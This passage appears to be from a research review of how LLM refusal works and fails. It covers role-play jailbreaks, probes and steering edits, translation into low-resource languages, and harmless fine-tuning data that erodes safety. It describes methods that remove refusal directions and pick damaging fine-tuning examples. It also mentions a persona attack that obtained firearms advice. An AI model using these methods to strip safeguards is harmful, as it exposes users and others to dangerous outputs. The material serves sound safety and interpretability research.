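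The harmful prompts in these measurements came from AdvBench, a set of harmful commands, and the harmless ones from UltraChat, a set of ordinary chats. Both directions may therefore include differences in style, which could raise the cosine between them in some layers. Chua and colleagues also retrained the model so that harmful prompts activated both directions together, and attacks then succeeded about 4.7 times less often on average. But the training also rewarded explicit refusals, so the drop alone does not show that linking the directions was responsible.

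Edits tend to work best in the middle layers. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that removing a harmfulness direction at one middle layer, typically between 14 and 18, made the model refuse substantially fewer of the jailbreak prompts it would normally refuse. Removing it at layer 4 or 30 reduced refusals by only 5 to 8 percentage points. Ball and colleagues also found weaker effects in early and late layers. Unfortunately, in Llama-3.1-8B the middle layers are also where harmfulness and refusal are hardest to tell apart.

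### Which token to read

The choice of token can change the explanation as much as the choice of layer. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into the same role-play prompt. This controls for the length and style of the role-play. They measured how much of the original difference between harmful and harmless requests survived:

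surviving share = (difference in role-play · difference in plain requests) / ‖difference in plain requests‖²

A share of 1 means that the difference is as strong along its original direction as before. When role-play had overcome refusal, the share in the late layers of three models was between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request's own tokens, but between 0.09 and 0.14 at the template tokens that open the reply. A researcher's conclusion about how strongly the model still registered the harm would therefore depend on which of these tokens they examined.

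When the model still refused, the share at the start of the reply was between 0.26 and 0.30. So most of the weakening occurred even when the jailbreak failed, and only the last part separated failures from successes. In some models, the plain prompts had a system message that the role-play prompts lacked, but Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition.

Chowdhury and colleagues then edited the states at the start of the reply. In the best settings, adding back the missing difference made the model refuse every time, although they computed and tested that edit on the same requests. Other edits worked on new requests but also increased refusals of harmless ones. In Gemma, reversing the average effect of the role-play scenario raised refusals of harmful requests by about 75 percentage points and refusals of the matched harmless ones by 87. Such an edit restores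 refusal but not the model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers say they have established causal influence, not a unique circuit or a complete account of role-play jailbreaks.

Token position also affects prediction. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) studied probes that were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts and read only the last prompt token. The probes detected about 95% of harmful requests from a separate benchmark. When the same requests appeared inside jailbreaks, detection fell to 72% in Llama-3.1-8B, 87% in Mistral 7B and 64% in OLMo3 7B. Making the probes up to sixteen times as wide did not reliably improve detection.

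For many of the missed jailbreaks, Doda could find the original request inside the prompt and apply the same probe there. The probe detected all 279 of these across the three models, which suggests the evidence of harm is present early and has faded by the last token. But when Doda used the probe's highest score anywhere in the prompt, it flagged all the jailbreaks and also every prompt in a set of harmless questions on sensitive-sounding topics. High scores at earlier tokens are common, so a high score at the request is weaker evidence than it seems.

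A model of how the states change from token to token did much better than the probe. In Llama, it caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the probe had missed, and it flagged 9.5% of the harmless questions, compared with 23% for the probe. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool and leaves interventions and attacks of controlled length to future work. The result is good evidence that using only the last token discards useful information, at least for a probe, but it does not show that the language model complied because that information faded.

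### Edits guided by probes

If jailbreaks shared one mechanism, a probe trained on some attacks should predict the success of others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict from the last prompt token whether an attempt would succeed. On types of attack included in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in three models and at least 70% in two others. On a type of attack left out of the training data, average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the probe, compared with 50% for guessing.

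Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features, while Ball and colleagues found that vectors transfer between attacks. Both results can be true because an edit can work by changing anything that refusal depends on, whereas a probe has to detect what the particular attack changed. In the toy model with two numbers, subtracting attack A's vector restores refusal under attack B, but a probe trained only on A would miss B because it would read the first number, which B doesn't change.

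Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to edit hidden states. A linear probe gives one direction, which they added to or subtracted from every token's state in the middle layer. For the most successful non-linear probe, a small network with eight hidden units, they changed each state step by step in whichever direction most affected the probe's prediction. They limited the strength of all edits to preserve the models' general abilities. The table shows how often five models, on average, complied with 100 plain harmful requests.

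| Edit | Towards compliance | Towards refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Non-linear probe | 41.0% | 4.8% |
| None | 21.0% | 21.0% |

They infer that models encode the features behind jailbreak success non-linearly. This is possible, but the two methods also differ in other ways. The linear edit moves every state along the same vector, while the non-linear edit adapts to each state and takes several steps. Each step is a weighted sum of at most eight fixed vectors, one for each hidden unit, so several linear directions applied selectively might work equally well. Because the requests were plain, the experiment shows that these edits can control compliance, but not that any of the 35 attacks works through the same features.

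### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, intervene on actual jailbreaks, many of them from the collection by Kirch and colleagues. They look for a few changes that would make one successful jailbreak fail. Their method, LOCA, works as follows:

1. Take a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. Pair up their tokens, repeating or skipping tokens of the plain request where the lengths differ.
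2. Get a list of candidate directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break hidden states into many directions that people can often interpret.
3. For every token and direction, estimate the effect of copying the plain request's value into the jailbreak run. The aim is to make the probabilities for the first token of the answer match those for the refused request.
4. Make the most helpful change, recompute the estimates, and repeat up to 20 times.

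The estimate in step 3 multiplies how steeply the mismatch in probabilities changes along the direction by how far apart the two states are along it. A direction scores well only if the jailbreak moved the state along it and the output is sensitive to that change. A cosine between the two states would capture only something like how far apart they are.

In Llama-3.1-8B, 6 to 8 changes in an early layer were enough on average to restore refusal. Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B needed about 9 to 12, in suitable layers. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, generally failed even after 20 changes. Both methods averaged their estimates over all tokens and chose all the changes at once. Kumar and Ahuja show that dropping either practice improves the results.

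In one example, a persona attack obtained advice on acquiring illegal firearms. Two changes at layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a direction that is active after harmful requests, and the other weakened a direction that is active when users ask for code. This fits the common explanation, since the attack had moved the prompt away from harmful requests and towards one kind of harmless request. At layer 3, the method needed five changes, and their meanings were much less clear. They involved directions associated with generic text, newsletters and chemical companies, and the last change strengthened a direction mostly active on harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja suspect they misinterpreted that direction.

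The method fails when a refusal and a harmful answer begin with the same token, because it then has almost nothing to correct. Some jailbreaks get the model to refuse first and then answer, and others make it start with unrelated text that opens with the same word as a refusal. This affected 10% of eligible jailbreaks in Llama and 5.5% in Gemma 2 2B. Kumar and Ahuja also had a judge assess full answers after 20 changes on a sample of 50 jailbreaks in Llama, and their method still beat the other two.

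A few changes can restore refusal without undoing what made the jailbreak work. In the toy model, raising the first number defeats attack B, although the attack lowered the second. LOCA avoids that particular mistake by copying only values that differ between the two runs, but a jailbreak changes many values, and most of them may be irrelevant to its success. LOCA also selects from tens of millions of combinations of token and direction by their effect on the output, so it risks finding ways to trigger refusal that the model does not normally use. Copying the jailbreak's values into the plain request would test whether the same few changes can also break refusal. Copying values from a harmless request would provide a control.

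As a check, Kumar and Ahuja paired the instruction tokens at random, and the method worked as well as before. They find this counterintuitive and suggest that most tokens in the plain request carry much the same safety information. If so, the changes may restore refusal by copying a general signal from the refused request, largely regardless of which words it comes from.

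## Unsafe answers in low-resource languages

Translation alone can make some harmful requests succeed. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated unsafe English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text for training models. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), this raised the rate at which requests got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. *How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026) still describes speakers of these languages as the least protected users.

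A model may give unsafe answers in a low-resource language for two broad reasons. It may fail to represent harm, so that its hidden states for a bomb-making request in Amharic look no different from those for a harmless request. Or it may represent the harm, but its later layers don't turn that information into a refusal. In the first case the model has to learn more about the language, while in the second it may need only a small adjustment.

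Two 2026 papers report findings that seem to conflict. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) found that harmful requests in four African languages project only weakly onto the English refusal direction. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found that a direction computed from high-resource languages still separates harmful from harmless requests in low-resource ones. Both papers respond to earlier evidence that refusal directions transfer between languages.

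### One refusal direction for many languages

That evidence comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They used Google Translate to put the English prompts from Arditi and colleagues' refusal study into 13 other languages. The resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, has 572 harmful test prompts per language. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of them in English, 3.5% in German and 82.9% in Yoruba, a West African language.

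Removing the English refusal direction made the models far more compliant in every language in which they normally refused. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. The English direction also had an effect in Yoruba, where removing it from Gemma 2 9B raised compliance from 57% to 87% and adding it lowered compliance to 28%. In most other languages, adding it lowered compliance to zero.

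The later layers respond to this direction in Yoruba, but the models still rarely refuse harmful requests in that language. Wang and colleagues argue that this is because the states for harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated outside English, which weakens the signal. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is high when states lie closer to their own group than to the other group. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. If separation explained refusal, Llama would be safer in Yoruba than in German, but it complied with more than twenty times as many harmful requests in Yoruba. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same reversal. Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how compact the Yoruba clusters are. That may be right, but the score can't explain why safety behaviour fails in Yoruba, because it puts the two languages in the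 wrong order.

### Weak alignment in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues focused on hidden states because they consider automatic judges unreliable in languages where models often produce garbled text. They translated Do-Not-Answer, an English set of prompts that models should refuse, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the literal translations and wrote a second version of each prompt, adapted to the local culture.

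The main comparison covers Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. At layers 14 to 24, the researchers computed the usual difference of averages at the last prompt token, which gives the refusal direction r in English and a displacement d in each target language. They computed the cosine between r and d, and also

retained share = (r · d) / (r · r)

A share of 100% means that harmful and safe prompts differ as much along r as they do in English. At layer 16, the share for literal translations was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, with a share of 27% and a cosine of 0.46. The other cosines ranged from −0.15 to 0.14.

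Drift is how much the average dot product with r differs between literal and localised prompts. Oppong and colleagues' framework includes a decision tree that uses such measures to classify each case as a successful transfer, a structural failure to map the language onto the English direction, or a failure due to cultural complexity. They don't report how many cases fall into each class, but conclude that structure and wording both matter. At layer 16, drift was at most about 3% of r · r, so cultural wording made little difference there.

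Cosines between the literal and localised displacements ranged from 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the concepts but don't use them to trigger refusal, which would be a failure to act. However, both displacements are measured from the same safe average, which can produce a high cosine on its own, as it can for jailbreak vectors.

The choice of safe prompts is a bigger problem. They come from a prompt-safety dataset for English, a collection of parallel English and Twi text for Twi, and two other datasets for the remaining languages. Each displacement therefore mixes harm with whatever else distinguishes the harmful prompts from that particular safe set. Suppose harm adds the same vector of length 1 in English and Twi, and the mismatch between datasets adds a vector of length 3 in each language, with all these vectors at right angles. Then

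cos(r, d) = 1 / (√10 × √10) = 0.1

even though both languages represent harm identically. If the two mismatches point slightly away from each other, with a dot product of −2, the cosine is −0.1.

Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to produce a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the target language, and found an average of about 1%. This estimate probably misses many refusals, since Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 39% of harmful prompts in Swahili, although the two studies used different prompts. Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational and recommend activation patching as a next step.

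### Decoding harm and restoring refusal

Aziz and colleagues did intervene in their study, which extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, the seven medium-resource languages between 0.1% and 1%, and the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) less than 0.1%. Each language has 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts. Averaged over three models, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 78.9% in medium-resource and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

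The researchers computed a single direction from all ten high-resource languages. They call it a harmfulness direction, but they built it the same way as the usual refusal direction. Removing it in a middle layer cut the refusal rate for harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

They then used each state's component along the direction to tell harmful from harmless prompts. The AUC, which is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance), was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the worst cases. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had smaller components than those in high-resource languages. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it.

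Aziz and colleagues added a small classifier as a gate to avoid refusing harmless prompts too. It uses the hidden state's components along ten directions derived from the high-resource languages. They trained it on examples from those languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. The method adds the harmfulness direction if the classifier labels a prompt harmful and removes it otherwise. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused.

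| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmful, low-resource, with gate | Harmless, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 28.8 | 62.7 | 13.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 | 90.8 | 10.1 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 32.5 | 48.0 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

These results are good evidence that the hidden states contain a signal that separates the two sets of prompts, and that later layers can often turn a stronger signal into a refusal. Translation errors are unlikely to fully explain the results, because the gate raised refusal by 44 to 74 percentage points on harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and three related languages.

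A weak signal doesn't explain every failure, though. The classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that Gemma still didn't refuse. But it had correctly flagged 68% of those that Qwen still didn't refuse, and adding the direction hadn't helped. This was especially common in Amharic, where 52% of all harmful prompts were still not refused after the classifier had flagged them and the method had added the direction.

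Some of these failures may not be dangerous, because the judge counts garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal. The native speakers in Oppong and colleagues' study found that Qwen's Amharic output was often corrupted and sometimes switched to Chinese or Japanese.

### How a low cosine can coexist with good decoding

A small component can still separate harmful from harmless prompts if it varies little within each group. Suppose that in English, harmful prompts average 10 along the refusal direction and harmless ones average 0, and the model refuses above 5. In Amharic, harmful prompts average 1 and harmless ones 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. The retained share is 10%, and the cosine is 0.1 if the two displacements are equally long. If the values are normally distributed, the AUC is still 0.92. But the model refuses almost nothing in Amharic, because even harmful prompts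 fall far below 5. Adding 4.5 to every Amharic prompt's value along the refusal direction would make the model refuse 84% of harmful prompts and 16% of harmless ones.

This reconciles much of the evidence, since a small retained share and a downward shift in scores are nearly the same finding. It can't explain the negative cosines, which mean that harmful prompts score lower than safe ones on average. Both papers tested Llama and Qwen in Amharic and Swahili. Oppong and colleagues found negative cosines in three of these four combinations, all except Llama in Swahili. An AUC far above 0.5 would be very surprising in those three if both papers had measured the same thing.

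Oppong and colleagues used an English direction, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages. They also used different layers for Llama (16 and 10), but nearly the same layers for Qwen (16 and 15), so depth is unlikely to explain the difference in results for Qwen. The prompts are the more likely cause. Oppong and colleagues changed the source of the safe prompts between languages, which can lower the cosine. PolyRefuse translates the same harmful and harmless prompts into every language, so any difference in style between the two sets appears in every language, which can raise the AUC.

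A direction can also influence refusal in a language where harmful and harmless prompts don't differ along it. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5-14B in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. At layer 30, where the intervention was made, the cosine between the English and Bashkir directions was about −0.01. Adding the English direction still lowered compliance with harmful Bashkir prompts from 88% to 41%, and removing it instead raised compliance to 98%. Removing the Bashkir direction barely changed compliance in English, which went from 5% to 6%. The later layers can therefore act on the English direction in Bashkir, but this doesn't show that the model recognises harm in Bashkir. The two languages aligned best around layers 35 to 40, well after the intervention.

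A model can also refuse harmful requests in a language that is not closely aligned with English. *Minionese* reports angles of 40° to 65° between the harmfulness subspace of English and those of other high-resource languages, such as French and German, in which the models usually refuse. An angle of 65° corresponds to a cosine of 0.42. In the lowest-resource languages, the angles approached 90°.

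### Harmless requests that look harmful

The high AUCs could reflect topic or style instead of harm. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages. They used two sets of prompts. The first, like PolyRefuse, contains harmful commands and unrelated harmless instructions. The second is XSTest, in which harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Prompt length alone distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.69 on the first set and 0.53 on XSTest. The table shows the probes' results in Qwen2.5-7B.

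| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Similar harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed the same pattern. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself gets worse in low-resource languages. To check whether poor translation was the cause, they translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar scores on this test, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese.

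However, back-translation can miss the errors that matter here. For example, a translation system might use the Amharic word for killing an animal in a harmless question about how to kill a Python process. The question may then sound violent in Amharic, but translating it back can still produce the original English. The number of tokens per word is another possible cause, because the tokenizer breaks Telugu and Amharic words into many pieces. When Balani and Panda controlled for both this and translation quality, the effect of resource level was no longer statistically significant, though nine languages are too few to be conclusive.

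Even in English, a difference-of-averages probe can do badly on this kind of test. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) pairs harmful and harmless requests that have the same topic and similar phrasing. Balani and Panda report that the probe's AUC fell from at least 0.996 on unrelated prompts to between 0.59 and 0.69 on these pairs. A direction like the one Aziz and colleagues used may therefore mostly track topic and wording, and a high AUC along it is weak evidence that a model recognises harm in any language.

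*Minionese* matched each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar structure and length, and trained separate probes for each language. The probes could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, with AUCs of at least 0.85, even where jailbreaks often succeeded. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC approached chance in late layers. In some languages, then, the main problem may be failing to act on harm, and in others failing to represent it.

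### An experiment that could decide

Balani and Panda propose adding the English harmfulness direction to the model's hidden states for prompts in low-resource languages, then checking whether similar harmful and harmless requests become easier to separate. But adding the same vector to every state moves both groups equally, so a linear probe at that layer would separate them no better than before, and any improvement could appear only in later layers.

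A more decisive experiment would combine matched prompts with activation patching. Native speakers would write pairs of harmful and harmless requests in Amharic, for example, with the same topic and similar wording, and produce English versions of both. *How I Aligned Your Model* offers a possible starting point, with more than a million multilingual prompts and a method for generating matched harmless versions, although language models did the validation. The researchers would then:

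1. Confirm that the chosen direction controls refusal in English, and that the model can answer harmless Amharic requests coherently.
2. Test whether a probe can separate new Amharic pairs, including pairs on topics absent from its training data.
3. Run each harmful Amharic request, replace its component along the direction with the value from the English version, and check whether the model refuses.
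4. Repeat step 3 with the value from the harmless English version, and with a random change of the same size, as controls.

| | Patching restores refusal | Patching does not restore refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe separates the pairs** | The model represents harm, but the signal along the direction is too weak | The model represents harm, but later layers do not act on this direction |
| **Probe does not separate the pairs** | The model probably fails to represent harm, though it could act on the signal | The model probably fails to represent harm, and later layers do not act on this direction either |

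The explanation probably varies with the model and the language. Gemma's refusal of harmful Sinhala prompts rose from 67% to 90% with the gate, which is consistent with a harm signal that is present but too weak. For Qwen in Amharic, strengthening the signal does not seem to be enough. Its AUC of 0.56 on similar prompts suggests that it may not represent harm well in that language.

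## Harmless fine-tuning data that weakens refusal

Refusal can also fail on requests in plain English after a developer fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on examples of a new task. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that this can happen even if every example is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They went through the examples five times in batches of 20, so the weights changed only 25 times. The harmfulness score, the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a judge marks as unsafe, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

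The training method makes a large difference. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, 100 Alpaca examples left the score at 2.4%. Any similarity score computed from the examples before training would be the same for both methods, so similarity cannot fully explain the collapse. It could still explain why some examples do more damage than others.

### Examples that resemble harmful ones

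He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, tried to find which harmless examples weaken refusal. They looked for ones that were close to harmful examples, such as a dangerous request with a compliant answer, and distant from safe examples. One version of their method compares hidden states by cosine similarity. The other compares gradients, which give the rate at which the model's loss, or error, on an example changes with each weight.

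Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, set out the approximation that makes gradients relevant. One small training step on example z, with step size η, lowers the loss on another example z′ by about

η × ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient. If z′ is a harmful request with a compliant answer, a positive product means that training on z makes that answer more likely. A cosine between hidden states has no such link to the effects of training. But the approximation covers only one small step, and gradients change as training continues.

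After fine-tuning on 100 examples that He and colleagues selected, a model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after fine-tuning on random examples. Random examples weakened refusal far more in Guo and colleagues' experiment than in this one, presumably because the models and training settings differed. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or maths questions, so their format may have weakened refusal, rather than any resemblance to harmful content.

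### Alignment data that resembles the task

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found damaging examples in the Alpaca dataset without comparing them with harmful data. They grouped the examples into 20 clusters by hidden state and randomly chose 100 from a cluster of list questions, such as a request for three tips for staying healthy. By their measure, fine-tuning on these did 15.7% more damage than fine-tuning on the 100 examples closest to harmful ones.

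They then proposed that a different similarity causes the collapse, namely that between the fine-tuning data and the alignment data, the refusals from which a model learned during safety training. If those refusals cover only a narrow range of text, they reason, later training on similar text is more likely to undo what the model learned. To test this, they carried out the safety training themselves, starting from base models that had received none:

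1. They collected 7,774 harmful prompts and paired them with answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which normally refuses such prompts.
2. They ran these refusals and the fine-tuning examples through a chat model without safety training, and recorded the final hidden state at the last token of each answer.
3. For each refusal, they averaged its cosine similarities with all the fine-tuning examples.
4. The 1,000 or 5,000 refusals with the highest averages became the High-Sim subset, and the same number with the lowest averages became the Low-Sim subset. A Random subset of the same size served as a control.
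5. They trained a model on each subset together with 52,000 ordinary chats, fine-tuned it on the new task, and measured its harmfulness score.

The table gives some of the scores for Llama 2. SAMSum contains 16,000 messenger-style conversations with summaries.

| Model and number of refusals | Fine-tuning data | High-Sim | Random | Low-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, 5,000 | None yet | 16.67 | 11.33 | 10.33 |
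| 13B, 5,000 | SAMSum | 80.33 | 76.33 | 70.00 |
| 7B, 5,000 | None yet | 7.00 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 7B, 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 |
| 7B, 5,000 | Explicitly harmful | 67.00 | 66.67 | 69.67 |
| 7B, 1,000 | None yet | 21.67 | 21.67 | 21.33 |
| 7B, 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.33 | 56.33 | 45.33 |

Hsiung and colleagues emphasise the 10.33-point gap between High-Sim and Low-Sim for the 13B model on SAMSum. Their tables contain larger gaps, up to 20 points for Gemma 2 2B on the same data with 1,000 refusals. Across four models, two subset sizes and four sets of fine-tuning data, High-Sim ended with a higher harmfulness score than Low-Sim in 31 of 32 comparisons, by 6.0 points on average. The exception is the 7B model with 5,000 refusals and explicitly harmful fine-tuning data.

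The Random subset fits the explanation less well. If similarity causes the damage, Random should rank in the middle, but on Alpaca it did worst in five of eight comparisons.

Much of the gap also existed before fine-tuning. Averaged over models and subset sizes, High-Sim models started 4.5 points worse than Low-Sim models and ended 6.0 points worse. A gap between scores near 80% is not quite comparable with one between scores near 10%, so it helps to compare the odds of a harmful answer (harmful answers divided by safe ones). For the 13B model on SAMSum, the odds were 1.75 times as high with High-Sim as with Low-Sim. Before fine-tuning they were already 1.74 times as high, based on scores averaged over the models for all four sets of fine-tuning data. The headline result is therefore weak evidence that similar refusals are less durable, because the model may have learned less from them in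 the first place.

The 7B models are a fairer test because they started level. Without any defence, High-Sim ended 2.6 points worse on average. When Hsiung and colleagues used either of two defences that mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data, High-Sim did worse in all 16 comparisons, by about 5 points on average. This is the best evidence for their claim. The consistency of these results matters more than the size of any single gap, because with about 300 test requests, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points.

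### What else the selection changes

Hsiung and colleagues intervened by using similarity to choose which refusals each model would learn from. This is better than comparing existing models, which differ in many other ways. But they could change the similarity only by changing the refusals, which also differ in topic, format and diversity. For instance, a High-Sim subset might leave out some types of harm that appear in the test, which would explain why several of these models started out less safe. The hidden state at the last token may also reflect how a refusal ends, perhaps with a warning or an offer of further help. Such a feature could produce the same ranking as the proposed cause, as second-order confounds can in brain comparisons.

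The similarity score may not even be specific to the task. Averaging a refusal's cosines with m fine-tuning examples is the same as taking one dot product,

average cosine = u · (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_m) / m

where u is the refusal's hidden state and the v's are those of the examples, all scaled to length 1. The task affects the ranking only through a single average vector. If all hidden states share a large component, as in the models that Timkey and van Schijndel studied, the average vectors for Alpaca and SAMSum will be nearly parallel. Almost the same refusals would then count as similar to both tasks.

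A crossed experiment could settle this. Researchers would train one model on the refusals most similar to Alpaca and another on those most similar to SAMSum, then fine-tune separate copies of each model on the two datasets. If similarity to the task matters, each model should lose more safety when fine-tuned on the dataset its refusals resemble than on the other. Matching the two sets of refusals for length, type of harm and diversity would remove the most obvious confounds.

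The top and bottom subsets of 5,000 also overlap, because there are only 7,774 refusals in total. They share 2,226 refusals, or 45% of each subset, which should shrink the gap. The gap was slightly smaller with 5,000 refusals than with 1,000, at 5.2 points compared with 6.9.

Similar refusals may protect a model less than dissimilar ones, but adding them generally helped. The full set of 7,774 refusals consists of the Low-Sim subset of 5,000 plus the 2,774 most similar ones. On Alpaca and SAMSum, using the full set gave a safer model than using the Low-Sim subset in seven of eight comparisons. For the 13B model on SAMSum, the harmfulness score was 53.33% with the full set and 70.00% with the Low-Sim subset.

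### Long lists

Lists turned up both among the examples closest to harmful ones and in the damaging cluster. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, found them again with a filter for damaging examples. They first looked for the layer with the most influence on refusal, by strengthening and weakening each layer's weights by 10% or 20% and counting how often the model refused. An example with hidden state h at that layer then gets the score

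cos(h, average state for compliance) − cos(h, average state for refusal)

Both averages come from the same 100 harmful requests, paired once with compliant answers and once with refusals.

In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest scores raised the harmfulness score on one benchmark from 3.5% to 39%, compared with 18.5% for random examples. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 with the lowest scores reduced it to 0%. The two groups look very different:

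| Alpaca examples | Lists per 1,000 | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 872 | 349 |
| Whole dataset | 276 | 138 |
| Lowest scores | 5 | 48 |

The way the filter works may partly explain this. Compliant answers to harmful requests are often long and detailed, while refusals tend to be short, so the difference between their averages probably includes length and format. Li and colleagues suggest that long lists weaken refusal because they disrupt the model's tendency to give short refusals. If so, format would itself be a cause, and similarity would only be a sign of it. Researchers could test this by rewriting the highest-scoring lists as prose with the same content and length.

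However, lists do not explain all the damage. When Li and colleagues removed the 2,000 highest-scoring examples from 10,000-example datasets on coding, medicine and mathematics, the share of the most harmful answers fell by at most 6 percentage points, and in one case not at all.

Li and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with Hsiung and colleagues' explanation that training on text resembling refusals undoes safety training. If that were right, the harmless examples closest to refusals should have been among the most damaging, but they made Li and colleagues' model safer. The two studies measure similarity differently. Hsiung and colleagues used a model without safety training, whose hidden states may not separate refusal from compliance. Their measure may therefore pick out text that shares a topic with the refusals, while Li and colleagues' may pick out text that also refuses.

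### Outlying examples and one-word answers

Guan and colleagues propose that the damage comes from outliers, harmless examples that are unusual for the model. They measure how unusual an example is by its self-influence, the dot product of its gradient with itself, or the gradient's squared length. Computing this score requires no harmful examples. Under plain gradient descent, a longer gradient means a larger change to the weights, so outliers might do more damage simply because they change the model more.

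The examples with the highest self-influence did weaken refusal, but more than 90% of them had very short answers. Guan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on random examples grouped by answer length, and examples with answers of fewer than four tokens greatly weakened refusal. They attribute this to shallow alignment, the finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which are all that a very short answer contains. The resulting model also gave very short answers, which limited the harm it could do.

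To find examples that led to longer harmful answers, they added a term for length:

score = log(self-influence + 1) + log(answer length + 1)

The new score directly rewards long answers, so it no longer measures only how unusual an example is. The table shows how harmful a judge rated Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, after fine-tuning on 100 examples. The rating before fine-tuning was 1.18.

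| Selection method | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Close to harmful examples, far from safe ones | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| Self-influence and length | 3.47 | 3.71 |

Both methods did about as much damage as fine-tuning on 100 explicitly harmful examples, which gave a rating of 3.55. Long lists and one-word answers can both weaken refusal, so a simple rule about length will not identify the dangerous examples.

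A harmless example's similarity to harmful data and how much of an outlier it is could both affect how much it weakens refusal. The effect of one training step on a harmful answer depends on the dot product of the training example's gradient and the harmful answer's gradient, which is the product of their lengths and the cosine between them. Suppose the harmful answer's gradient is (1, 0). Harmless examples with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both have a cosine of 0.6 with it, but their dot products are 3 and 0.3 because the first gradient is ten times longer. An example with gradient (0, 5) is as much of an outlier as the one with (3, 4), since their gradients are equally long, but its dot product is 0. For a single step, the effect therefore depends on both the gradient's direction, which similarity measures, and its length, which self-influence measures.

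No such formula connects self-influence with the similarity Hsiung and colleagues measure between refusals and task data. The two explanations are compatible, since similarity concerns the refusals a model learned from and self-influence concerns the examples that later undo them. To test whether each has its own effect, researchers could choose fine-tuning examples that are high on both scores, low on both, or high on only one, while matching their length and format.

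### Ranking a whole dataset

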